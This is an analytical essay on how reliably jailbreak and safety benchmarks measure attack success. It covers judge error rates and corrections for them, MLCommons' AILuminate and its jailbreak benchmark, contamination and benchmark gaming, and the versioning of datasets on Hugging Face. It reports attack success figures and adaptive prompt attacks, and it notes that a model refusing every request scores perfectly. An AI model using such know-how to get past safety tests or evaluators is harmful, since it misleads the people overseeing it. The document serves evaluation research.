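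Real comparisons can be just as unstable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Switching to a ChatGPT judge changed the rates to 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.02, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.05:

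E(ASR) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

The measured rate is more than three times the true one, and almost three quarters of the counted successes are false. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.01, the measured rate falls only to about 0.059, and it would still be 0.05 for a system that never complied.

Multiple attempts add to the problem, because the judge can make a mistake on each response. If its errors were independent, a 5% false positive rate would produce a 92% success rate over 50 attempts, even against a system that never complied. Errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, so the real effect should be smaller. It may still account for part of the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating plain prompts.

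### Correcting for the judge

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) recovers the true rate of 0.02. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from responses labeled by people, then calculates a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

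The formula needs very good estimates when the true rate is low. If the evaluator in the example estimates the FPR at 0.03 instead of 0.05, the corrected rate is 4.3%, and at 0.07 it is negative. Estimating an FPR of 0.05 to within two percentage points takes about 460 human-labeled failed attacks, and even then the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.3%.

The correction can be useless when there are only a few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it on a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one set of films, the judge's error rate had to be estimated from only three titles that people had found to be outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

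A poor judge can make the corrected rate unreliable even with plenty of labels. If it recognizes 60% of successes but also counts 50% of failures as successes, the formula's denominator is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

The correction can also fail when researchers estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology exam questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge could barely distinguish the more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model). The judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence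 interval that excluded zero.

Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points. Fiedler also tried a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. It identified the better model but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. In cases like this, it makes sense to find a better judge or have people label more of the responses.

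### What recent studies found about judges

Unlike biology questions, jailbreaks have no answer key, so people have to decide what counts as a success before they can estimate a judge's error rates. Published estimates of those rates vary widely.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports the most reassuring figures. Mu ran six judges on two datasets of human-labeled responses, the first with 400 responses and the second with 330. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

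Some of the other judges were less reliable than their accuracy suggests. People had labeled just 73 of the second dataset's 330 responses as successes, so JailbreakBench's judge could be right on 85.5% of the dataset even though only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. The human labels aren't perfect either. Agreement among the first dataset's three annotators was 0.823, where 1 means complete agreement. Mu points out that each dataset came from a team that had built one of the six judges, so the labels may share that judge's assumptions. JADES also led on the other team's dataset, which makes its result more convincing.

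*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench prompts, and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had counted as successes. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper prints this percentage next to the wrong count. The team also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would have given 50%.

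The way the team selected responses explains part of the difference from Mu's results. Most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, never reached the human labelers, and the first judge had wrongly marked every harmless response in the sample as a successful attack. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to hard cases, not to all model responses. The selection also left out any successes that the first judge had missed, so the data can't be used to calculate that judge's overall TPR.

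Without a TPR, the team corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of counted successes that were real. In the low-rate example above, this gives 0.018 instead of the true 0.02, a small error because the judge missed few successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, so the judge had many chances to err.

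Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some prompts they agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, much as two laboratories can share an error if they calibrate with the same faulty solution. Selecting the 41 prompts that judges found easiest worked better, raising average accuracy to 70%, but it introduced the same bias toward easy cases as Genome in a Bottle's early benchmark regions.

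Even the choice of language model behind a judge can change the result drastically. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, ran an attack on AdvBench with three small language models as judges, asking each the same yes-or-no question about the responses. The reported success rates were 6%, 10% and 88%. Each judge also guided the attack during its run, so the three scored different responses, which may account for some of the gap.

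Davis and colleagues propose another kind of judge, which infers a request from the response alone and then checks whether that request matches the original better than some similar decoys do. With the same three language models, the attack success rates were between 36% and 48%. This judge rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes. On responses that people had classed as substantive answers, its average error was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges can therefore agree more closely with one another and still all underestimate the success rate.

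### Relabeled datasets and the meaning of success

Some of these disagreements are about definitions. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* counts an attack as successful only if the response would help someone carry out the harmful task. Its judge looks up each step on the web and checks that the steps are in a workable order. The team sampled 49 to 68 responses labeled "success" from each of three datasets, and the judge rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of each sample. It accepted all 77 from a fourth dataset.

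The same team collected 154 responses in which models deliberately gave false information while appearing helpful. JADES, running on a different language model than in Mu's tests, counted 79% of them as successes. The team's own judge still counted 42%. Whether counting them is an error depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants a model to refuse would regard false instructions as a safeguard failure, while someone estimating the danger to the public would not.

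Relabeling can also increase the number of harmful items. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reviewed cases where an automated system had found a policy violation despite the dataset's label. They changed a label only if all three agreed with the system. The share of changed labels was 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two established safety datasets. The reviewers judged the system's reasoning instead of labeling from scratch, which probably made agreement more likely. The audit also concentrated on violations that the labels had missed, so it can't measure either dataset's total error rate.

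### These prompts or all prompts like them

Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear which prompts an attack success rate describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Its examples use 22 models and three benchmarks of ordinary questions, but the distinction applies equally to attack prompts.

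In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and 80 always fail, so the attack success rate on these prompts is exactly 20%. If they are a random sample from a larger population, however, the population's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Running the same prompts again doesn't narrow this range, so the evaluator needs new ones. Near-duplicates like those in AdvBench would widen the range. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not across the wider population of questions.

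Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy if its assumptions hold, and it can help identify questionable items. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the questions that were difficult for the systems were often not the ones that the question writers had rated as difficult. Applied to the 160 "harmful" prompts, such an analysis would probably have flagged those that almost every system answers, including the one about dating apps.

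Generalized accuracy still covers only prompts similar to those in the test. AdvBench's prompts are not a sample of real attackers' requests, so no confidence interval computed from them applies to those requests.

### What a certificate could contain

A producer could certify some values for an attack dataset if the certificate fixed everything on which they depend:

| Value | Could a producer certify it? | What it depends on |
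|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that reviewers confirm | Yes | Dated policy, reviewers, sample |
| Judge's TPR and FPR on stored responses | Yes | Judge version, success criterion, human labels |
| Success rate of one unchanging model | Yes, as a check on the user's setup | The whole procedure |
| Success rate of the dataset in general | No | Systems the producer hasn't tested |
| Judge's error rates on a new system | No | Responses nobody has labeled |
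| Rate of compliance with real attackers | No | Requests outside the dataset |

Confidence in the labels is the easiest value to provide. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of records of what AI agents did, two reviewers independently checked the labels on every item. A third settled disagreements, and the team corrected faulty labels before release. Reviewers could have checked the 160 prompts the same way in a few days, and publishing the number of disagreements would have warned users about the political category.

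Certifying judge error takes more work. The producer would store a set of model responses, have people label them using a written success criterion, and run the judge on them. If the set contained 500 successes and 500 failures, and the judge counted 450 of the successes and 25 of the failures as successes, the certificate could give a TPR of 90% ± 2.6 points and an FPR of 5% ± 1.9 points. The certificate should also break these figures down by target model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, because an average can hide differences like the one that produced 0.60 and 0.46.

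Stored responses are the closest equivalent in red-teaming to a reference material such as rice flour, because their text doesn't change. Users with a different judge can run it on the same responses and compare its verdicts with the human labels. The judge has to stay fixed too, which favors models that anyone can download over commercial ones that may be updated. The judge's error rates apply only to responses like the stored ones, so a user who tests a new system has to label some of its responses before using those rates to correct its measured success rate. If the true success rate is 2%, finding 100 real successes by random sampling means reading about 5,000 responses.

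A producer could also run the prompts on a downloadable model and publish the success rate, an allowance for variation between runs, and every setting used. A user who repeated the procedure and got 30% instead of the certified 12% would know to look for a mistake in the setup before testing anything else. Food laboratories use the flour in the same way, and they don't use its certificate to estimate how much arsenic is in people's meals.

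## AILuminate: hidden prompts and a standing producer

Most attack datasets have no long-term producer to take responsibility for a certificate, because the research teams that make them soon move on to other work. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of machine-learning systems, has maintained and extended a safety benchmark called AILuminate since 2024. MLCommons may therefore be the closest thing in AI safety to a reference material producer.

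AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots in 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to privacy. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) covered the release of v1.0, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built the benchmark.

### Prompts by contract

MLCommons bought its prompts from three suppliers, which provided roughly equal shares. It found more than 25 candidates through direct contacts or an open call and invited six to submit full proposals. Six members scored the proposals on criteria such as method and previous work, while another member managed the process. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* gives one supplier's account of the work.

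The suppliers had to write new prompts, divided evenly among the hazards and between two kinds of user. "Naive" users ask for harmful help directly, while "knowledgeable" ones try simple tricks, such as claiming to be safety researchers. The suppliers also had to record whether a language model had helped with each prompt, and their contracts barred them from licensing the data to anyone else.

Checks on the delivered prompts were lighter. Fifteen volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts across four languages, or roughly 110 to 190 prompts per language if they divided the work evenly. Even if the sample was random and every prompt passed, about 2% of the prompts in a language could be unrealistic. Ghosh and colleagues report only that the suppliers "generally satisfied" the checks.

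MLCommons drew AILuminate's 24,000 English prompts at random from one pool and divided them equally into a practice set and an official set. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for the published grades. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

### What counts as a violation

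MLCommons defines each hazard by the responses it allows. A response may describe fraud, for example, but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. A harmless answer to a mislabeled prompt therefore doesn't count as a violation, which avoids one problem with the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.

Some definitions are narrow. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators don't check whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass in this category. The rule makes labels more consistent, but a reader who sees a good grade for "specialized advice" may assume somebody checked the advice.

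An automated evaluator judges the responses by combining the verdicts of several language models. To train and check it, two companies had people label sample responses, with each label decided by a majority vote of three raters. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models the evaluator uses or how it combines them, because a developer who knew could install the same evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

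MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and they publish an error band that can cover more than one grade.

### Grades against a moving reference

The grade depends on the share of responses that the evaluator counts as violations:

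| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their scores. At least two such models therefore always get a grade of Good or better, however unsafe they are in absolute terms.

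The reference rate also changes. A chatbot with 2% violations is Good when the reference rate is 2%, but only Fair if better small models bring the rate down to 1%. This encourages developers to keep improving, but it makes grades from different years hard to compare. Measurements of arsenic in rice remain comparable because the milligram is a fixed unit that doesn't depend on how well farmers are doing.

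Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference substantially reduces the effect of the evaluator's strictness, because the evaluator is equally strict with both systems. That would hold if the evaluator's errors multiplied every violation rate by the same factor, but false alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which pushes their ratio toward 1. For example, if an evaluator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, a chatbot with a true rate of 1% has a measured rate of 5.85%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% has a measured rate of 8.4%. The chatbot gets a Good because the measured ratio is 0.70, although the true ratio of 0.25 would earn it a Very Good.

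False alarms matter even more for the top grade. In a set of 12,000 prompts, the Excellent grade allows 12 violations. An evaluator that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 500 would report about 24 violations for a perfectly safe system. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system has been rated Excellent in either that benchmark or AILuminate v1.0. The models may not be safe enough, but evaluator errors could also be part of the reason.

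MLCommons also tested OLMo 1.0, an older open model, as a control. OLMo's weights don't change, so retesting it with each new version of the benchmark would help show whether a shift in scores came from the chatbots or the benchmark.

### The jailbreak benchmark

The main benchmark leaves out expert attackers. MLCommons covers some of their techniques in a separate jailbreak benchmark, which compares a model's safety scores before and after MLCommons rewrites the prompts as attacks. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap. It reports that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack in v0.5, and that the average safety score fell by 19.81%. MLCommons doesn't name the models in the results, and it keeps the attacks secret.

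The v0.5 evaluator missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. If these rates were the same with and without an attack, the false alarms would cancel out in the subtraction, but the measured gap would be only about 53% of the true one (0.829 − 0.297). But a judge's error rates probably vary with the attack, so nobody can tell from the published figures how far off the average is. MLCommons calls the error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

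MLCommons planned to release v1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published v0.7, which classifies attacks by how they work and sets out a method for testing them. MLCommons (2026) said, "This is not a Benchmark release." In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they had not analyzed the evaluator's reliability separately for each type of attack, so comparative results could mislead. They want the next release to include that analysis and auditable code for generating the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also appeared as a paper in 2026, but in June the MLCommons website still listed v0.5, marked as a draft.

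Holding back the results was a good decision, much like NIST's choice to leave the arsenic species in its rice flour uncertified at first.

### How attack data goes stale

A prompt can become less useful as a test even if its text never changes. The most obvious cause is contamination, when developers train a model on the test prompts. The jailbreak benchmark is exposed to this because its baseline uses 1,200 prompts from the public demo set, according to MLCommons' methodology. Suppose a model's safety score is 90% on the plain prompts and 70% under attack. If training on the public prompts raises these scores to 98% and 72%, the gap grows from 20 to 26 points, and the model looks less resilient even though it improved on both tests.

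A test can also become saturated, meaning most models do so well that it no longer distinguishes them. This can happen without contamination, because models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months. In an AILuminate pilot that combined images with text, commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time, compared with up to 14% for open systems. The team concluded that it needed harder cases.

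Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent saturation. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses private test items, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 1.4% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The test can still distinguish these two models, but it will take many more items to distinguish two models that are both near 1%.

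Developers can also tune a model's defenses to the test without training on any prompt. Since AILuminate counts only violations, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. MLCommons forbids developers from making a system selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, but nobody can tell from the score whether they did. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index, launched on December 1, that also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything loses points.

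Finally, attackers change their methods. PRISM Eval, a company that ran a study for MLCommons, raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adapting them to the model. A fixed set of prompts can't adapt like this, so a good score on it becomes weaker evidence as attackers get better tools.

### Setting an expiry date

Unlike NIST's rice flour, AILuminate has no fixed period of validity, so users can't know in advance how long a grade will remain valid. A version becomes obsolete when MLCommons deprecates it. Developers who still advertise a result from that version must state that the result is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making."

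An expiry date is harder to choose for prompts than for flour because contamination may make the same prompts useless for testing one company's models while they still work well for another's. The producer therefore needs to test each model for contamination as well as set an expiry date for the dataset.

AILuminate's design makes it possible to test whether a developer has tuned a model to the practice set. The practice and official sets are random draws from the same pool, so a model that hasn't been tuned to the practice set should have about the same violation rate on both. If a model has 0.7% violations on the practice set and 1.0% on the official set, the developer has probably tuned it to the practice set, because the difference of 0.3 percentage points exceeds the 95% margin of about 0.23 points, assuming independent prompts. A difference this small wouldn't invalidate the official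 grade, but a large one would be a reason to look more closely.

Comparing a model's violation rates on the official and reserve prompts can reveal whether the official set has leaked. Suppose a model's violation rate is 1% on the 12,000 official prompts and 2% on the reserve prompts. With 1,200 reserve prompts, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, small enough to detect the difference. With 300, it is about 1.6 points, and the leak could go unnoticed. The reserve prompts must be as difficult as the official ones, which is easiest to ensure if the producer sets them aside at random before anyone uses the dataset.

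Chemists store samples in the heat to see how fast they deteriorate, and a producer could run a similar test on prompts. It would train an open model on the practice prompts and measure how much the model's score on the official set improved. A large improvement would suggest that releasing practice prompts shortens the official set's useful life.

None of these comparisons can detect a change in real misuse, because all the prompts in the pool become outdated together. In an appendix on possible failures, MLCommons commits to updating its tests as user behavior changes. But it has not adopted suggestions to collect prompts from deployed systems or compare its prompts with real traffic, so it may not notice when an update is due.

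The producer could reasonably certify a set for a fixed period, such as six months, and withdraw it sooner if several models did significantly worse on fresh prompts. Six months is a guess, but the producer could adjust it after a few retests.

### What outsiders can inspect

Hidden prompts should last longer than public ones, but outsiders who doubt an AILuminate grade can't examine the prompts, responses and evaluator behind it. By contrast, a chemist who doubts NIST's arsenic value for a reference material can buy a bottle and measure the arsenic with a different method.

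The public prompts partly solve this problem. If MLCommons chose them at random from the practice set, they are also a fair sample of the hidden set. A reviewer who checked all 1,200 and found no defects could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the hidden prompts are defective. Other producers of hidden datasets could easily publish a sample for this purpose, if they confirm that it is random.

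The evaluator is harder to check. Developers can use an online practice test that runs the same private evaluator as the official test, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. The ban prevents companies from advertising flattering practice scores, but it could also deter critics from publishing evidence that the evaluator is wrong. An exception for research on the benchmark itself would solve this. The online test also makes the evaluator less secret, because a developer could collect thousands of its verdicts and use them to train a similar filter.

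The official prompts are not completely hidden either. MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' online services, so the prompts passed through the developers' computers, which the appendix lists as a risk. MLCommons had also not adopted a suggestion to search the internet for leaked prompts or to include canaries, distinctive strings that can reveal whether a model trained on the data. Nothing in the paper suggests that a developer has misused the prompts, but because of these gaps MLCommons might not find out if one did.

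In July 2026, NIST started a program that could reduce this risk, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers contribute datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for NIST to test in a sequestered environment. NIST (2026) presents itself as a neutral third party and plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. If NIST runs the models on its own computers, developers never receive the test data, but some may not want to hand over their best models.

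AITE is still small, and it doesn't test safety. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST says the first tasks involve image analysis. NIST acts as a testing laboratory in AITE, not as a producer. According to its road map, NIST will choose early data providers by how easy and useful it expects their tests to be, and it sets no requirements for label accuracy. The secure environment keeps datasets secret but doesn't ensure their quality.

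### Paying for the test

MLCommons receives support from companies whose models it tests. The AILuminate paper lists authors from Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and gives Google as the affiliation of Peter Mattson, MLCommons' founder and president. The benchmark's sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance program backed by Google, Microsoft, KPMG and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). Developers will be able to use its private benchmarks before releasing a model, and a risk label will summarize the results for buyers. Such ties raise questions about independence, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar questions about outside evaluators generally.

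Developers can also keep their results out of the published list. On its French results page, MLCommons names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. Naming these models is better than leaving them out silently. But companies that expect poor grades have the most reason to opt out, so the published grades may be better than the market as a whole would receive.

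In its defense, MLCommons says its board includes academics and companies of different sizes, and its working group is open to anyone. At the launch, it also stressed that the tested models had no prior exposure to the prompts and no access to the evaluator. This is a good answer to the suspicion that sponsors saw the test beforehand, but it doesn't address whether they influenced design choices such as which hazards to include or where to set the grades. Industry involvement is also useful because few academic groups could pay for 24,000 new prompts and years of maintenance.

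### MLCommons as a producer

Measured against ISO 17034, MLCommons already performs many of the functions of a reference material producer:

| Function | What MLCommons does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Defines hazards, users and intended use | Comparison with real misuse |
| Subcontractors | Scores proposals, sets contract terms | Published defect rate for the prompts |
| Values and uncertainty | Uses human labels, reports evaluator error | Estimates for other sources of error |
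| Stability | Keeps reserve prompts, plans retests | Expiry date |
| Corrections | Numbers versions, updates results | Firm commitment to fix defects |
| Impartiality | Has a mixed board and open working group | Outside accreditation |

Under the messaging guidelines, MLCommons provides the benchmark "as is" and doesn't guarantee that it will correct defects. Such disclaimers are common for software and don't mean that MLCommons ignores errors, but NIST promised more to buyers of its rice flour.

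The lack of accreditation is a bigger gap. The appendix to the AILuminate paper lists more than 50 ways the benchmark could fail and records which safeguards MLCommons has adopted. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) later developed this list into a method for scoring other benchmarks. The appendix is unusually candid, but it is a self-assessment. "Peter and Kurt", apparently Mattson and his coauthor Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons, affirmed the entries, which are dated January 30, 2015, almost ten years before the benchmark's release. The date is presumably a typing error that an outside assessor would have caught.

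An outside assessor could also inspect the official prompts while keeping them secret. Under a confidentiality agreement, the assessor could read a random sample of the prompts, compare the evaluator's verdicts with human labels, and publish the error rates. ISO wrote its standard for physical materials, so an accreditation body would first have to adapt the requirements to datasets. But MLCommons could hire an independent reviewer to do the same checks now.

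## Dataset records on Hugging Face: revisions, DOIs and citation metadata

Many makers of attack datasets have no organization like MLCommons to look after their data, so they upload the files to Hugging Face, add a description and leave the rest to users. Hugging Face stores each dataset in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation or decide whether to trust the prompts usually has to start from that repository.

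SORRY-Bench, which tests whether language models refuse unsafe requests, has a fairly informative record. Its March 2025 version contains 440 basic prompts, ten in each of 44 categories. The makers also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, such as with misspellings or in another language, which adds 8,800 prompts. The main entries come from the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), the description on the dataset's Hugging Face page:

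| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | "2025/03", in the title |
| Latest change | Removed the category "Impersonation" |
| Origin | Mostly new prompts, some rewritten from ten older datasets |
| License | Custom agreement |
| Suggested citation | A 2025 conference paper |
| Commit hash or DOI in the citation | None |

People often treat a careful record as a sign of good data, but its fields support quite different claims:

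| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| These are the same bytes | Commit hash or file checksum |
| People can find the data again | DOI and an archive that keeps a copy |
| The data came from this source | Provenance records |
| The labels are correct | Validation, such as checking a random sample |

A pinned revision refers to one exact version of a dataset, which ensures only that everyone who uses it has the same bytes. If a prompt has the wrong harm label, they all get the same wrong label.

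### What a commit hash fixes

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a program that tracks changes to files. When a maintainer saves a change, Git records a snapshot called a commit. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, from the content of each file. It then combines these hashes with the file names, the previous commit's hash, the author, the date and a message to compute a 40-character hash for the whole commit. Changing one letter of one prompt changes the file's hash and therefore the commit's hash. Two different snapshots are extremely unlikely to have the same hash by accident.

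Branches and tags are names that point to commits. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* gives the example of a code repository whose branch "main" points to one commit and whose tag "v1.0" points to another. The main branch moves whenever a maintainer adds a commit to it, so two evaluators who load "main" a week apart may get different prompts. A tag normally stays where it is, but a maintainer can delete it and recreate it on a different commit. Inspect Evals, in *Best Practices for Evaluations*, therefore tells contributors to pin datasets by commit hash.

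Identical prompts can have different hashes. A maintainer who corrects a typo in a dataset's description creates a new commit hash without changing the data. Hugging Face also converts the first 5 gigabytes of most datasets to a table format called Parquet and stores the result separately from the original files. An evaluator who loads the Parquet copy and one who loads the original may therefore run identical prompts from files with different checksums. They would have to compare the prompts directly to confirm that they match.

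An evaluator who pins a revision doesn't receive later corrections, just as a laboratory that relies on a printed certificate misses NIST's later withdrawal of a value. Someone has to check the repository periodically for changes and decide whether to pin a newer revision.

### Deleted, hidden and renamed repositories

A commit hash identifies data but doesn't preserve it. Hugging Face warns that deleting a repository is irreversible. If the owner deletes it, users can still check a surviving clone against the hash, but they can't recover the data from the hash alone.

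An owner can also make a repository private. Other users who visit its address then get a "not found" error, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, so they may not be able to tell whether the data still exists. A gated repository stays visible, but users must share their username and email address with its owners before they can download the files. An automated evaluation that pins the correct revision can therefore still fail because nobody requested access.

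Renaming a repository causes less trouble because Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, according to an answer in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. But a working address doesn't guarantee a version history. Hugging Face now offers storage buckets as well as repositories, and bucket owners can overwrite files without leaving a revision to pin.

Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping a copy of a dataset, if the license allows it. SORRY-Bench's license forbids users to pass the dataset to third parties, and its makers can require anyone to delete all copies at any time. A catalog therefore can't host a backup without the makers' permission, and an evaluator may no longer have the prompts when a critic questions the results. Some control is reasonable for attack prompts, because the makers may discover that one is more dangerous than they thought. Even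 so, evaluators have less assurance of keeping their material than a laboratory that buys NIST's rice flour, which can keep the bottle after the certificate expires.

### What a DOI adds

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent name for a paper, dataset or other object, registered with information such as the object's address and creators. *DOI Persistence*, from the DOI registration organization DataCite, says that DOIs cannot be deleted. A DOI still leads to an object that has moved, as long as somebody updates the registered address.

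A dataset's DOI should refer to a particular version. *Our Rationale for Dataset DOIs* (2026), from the ocean research data repository BCO-DMO, describes a DOI as an identifier for files and metadata at a specific point in time. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner has to request a DOI, which applies to the current revision. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that the owner can generate a new DOI after changing the data, and that the new DOI makes the previous one outdated. If the owner changes the data without requesting a new DOI, the record may no longer match the latest files.

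A DOI also makes the data harder to remove. Once a Hugging Face dataset has one, its owner must ask the company to delete, rename or hide it. This is more protection than a commit hash gives, but Hugging Face has removed a DOI from a dataset on request, which allowed the owner to delete or hide the data. An archive that commits to keeping its own copy would offer stronger protection.

The permanence of a dataset with a DOI can conflict with the rights of others. In the forum post *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, a user describes building a dataset from several permissively licensed sources. The owner of one source later withdrew its license and forbade republication, but the DOI prevented the user from deleting the combined dataset. Many open licenses can't be revoked for people who already have the data, so the user may not have done anything wrong.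 To show this, the user would need a record of each source's license at the time of copying, preferably with the commit hash.

### Where the prompts came from

Provenance records give a dataset documentary traceability, like the records that connect a vial of HG002 DNA to its donor. SORRY-Bench lists ten older datasets that supplied some of its prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, so an evaluator can tell that results on SORRY-Bench and AdvBench may overlap. To remove the shared prompts, the evaluator would need a source for each row, which JailbreakBench gives for its own rows. SORRY-Bench rewrote the prompts it reused, so a search for exact duplicates could miss many of them.

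Hugging Face automatically labels some copies of datasets. One user's copy of AgentHarm, an attack dataset for AI agents, has the label "Duplicated from" and the name of the original repository (Hugging Face, *AgentHarm*). The label does not include the original's commit hash, so a user has to compare the files to find out whether the copy is up to date. The license is listed only as "other", so the user also has to look elsewhere for the terms.

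The same page has tags for two papers. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the site adds such a tag when the card links to a paper on arXiv. The linked paper might have introduced the dataset or merely influenced it, so a tag alone doesn't show that the paper describes these prompts.

### When a citation names the wrong data

SORRY-Bench's suggested citation is for a paper, which doesn't automatically change when the dataset does. The first preprint dates from June 2024. In the March 2025 version of the dataset, the makers removed the "Impersonation" category because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied with such requests. Each category had ten prompts, so the dataset shrank from 450 prompts to 440.

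The second reason for the removal is debatable. If most models comply with a kind of request, the request may be harmless, or the models may all be unsafe in the same way. Either way, removing the prompts affects the scores. Suppose a model complies with all ten impersonation prompts and 80 of the other 440. Its compliance rate is 20.0% on the old version (90 of 450) and 18.2% on the new one (80 of 440). A reader who compared these figures might conclude that the model had become safer.

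A citation can't always show which version of a dataset somebody used. The *SORRY-Bench* conference paper (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes 440 prompts. The second version of the preprint describes 44 categories under the same arXiv number as the original. Someone who looks up a reference from 2024 may now find a description of a smaller dataset than the one the citing researchers used.

Tools and catalogs add to the ambiguity about versions. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, loads the March 2025 data but refers users to the arXiv paper. AIMS's Stanford catalog page for *SORRY-Bench* lists 450 items. That may be correct for the responses AIMS analyzed, which could come from the earlier version, but the current dataset has ten fewer basic prompts.

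Researchers can show which version of a dataset they used by citing the data as well as the paper. A good data citation would give the repository's name, the full commit hash, the file and the number of prompts they ran. For SORRY-Bench, "sorry_bench_202503.csv, 440 prompts" would distinguish the two versions, and the hash would also reveal smaller changes. The paper still needs its own citation to credit the authors and direct readers to their methods.

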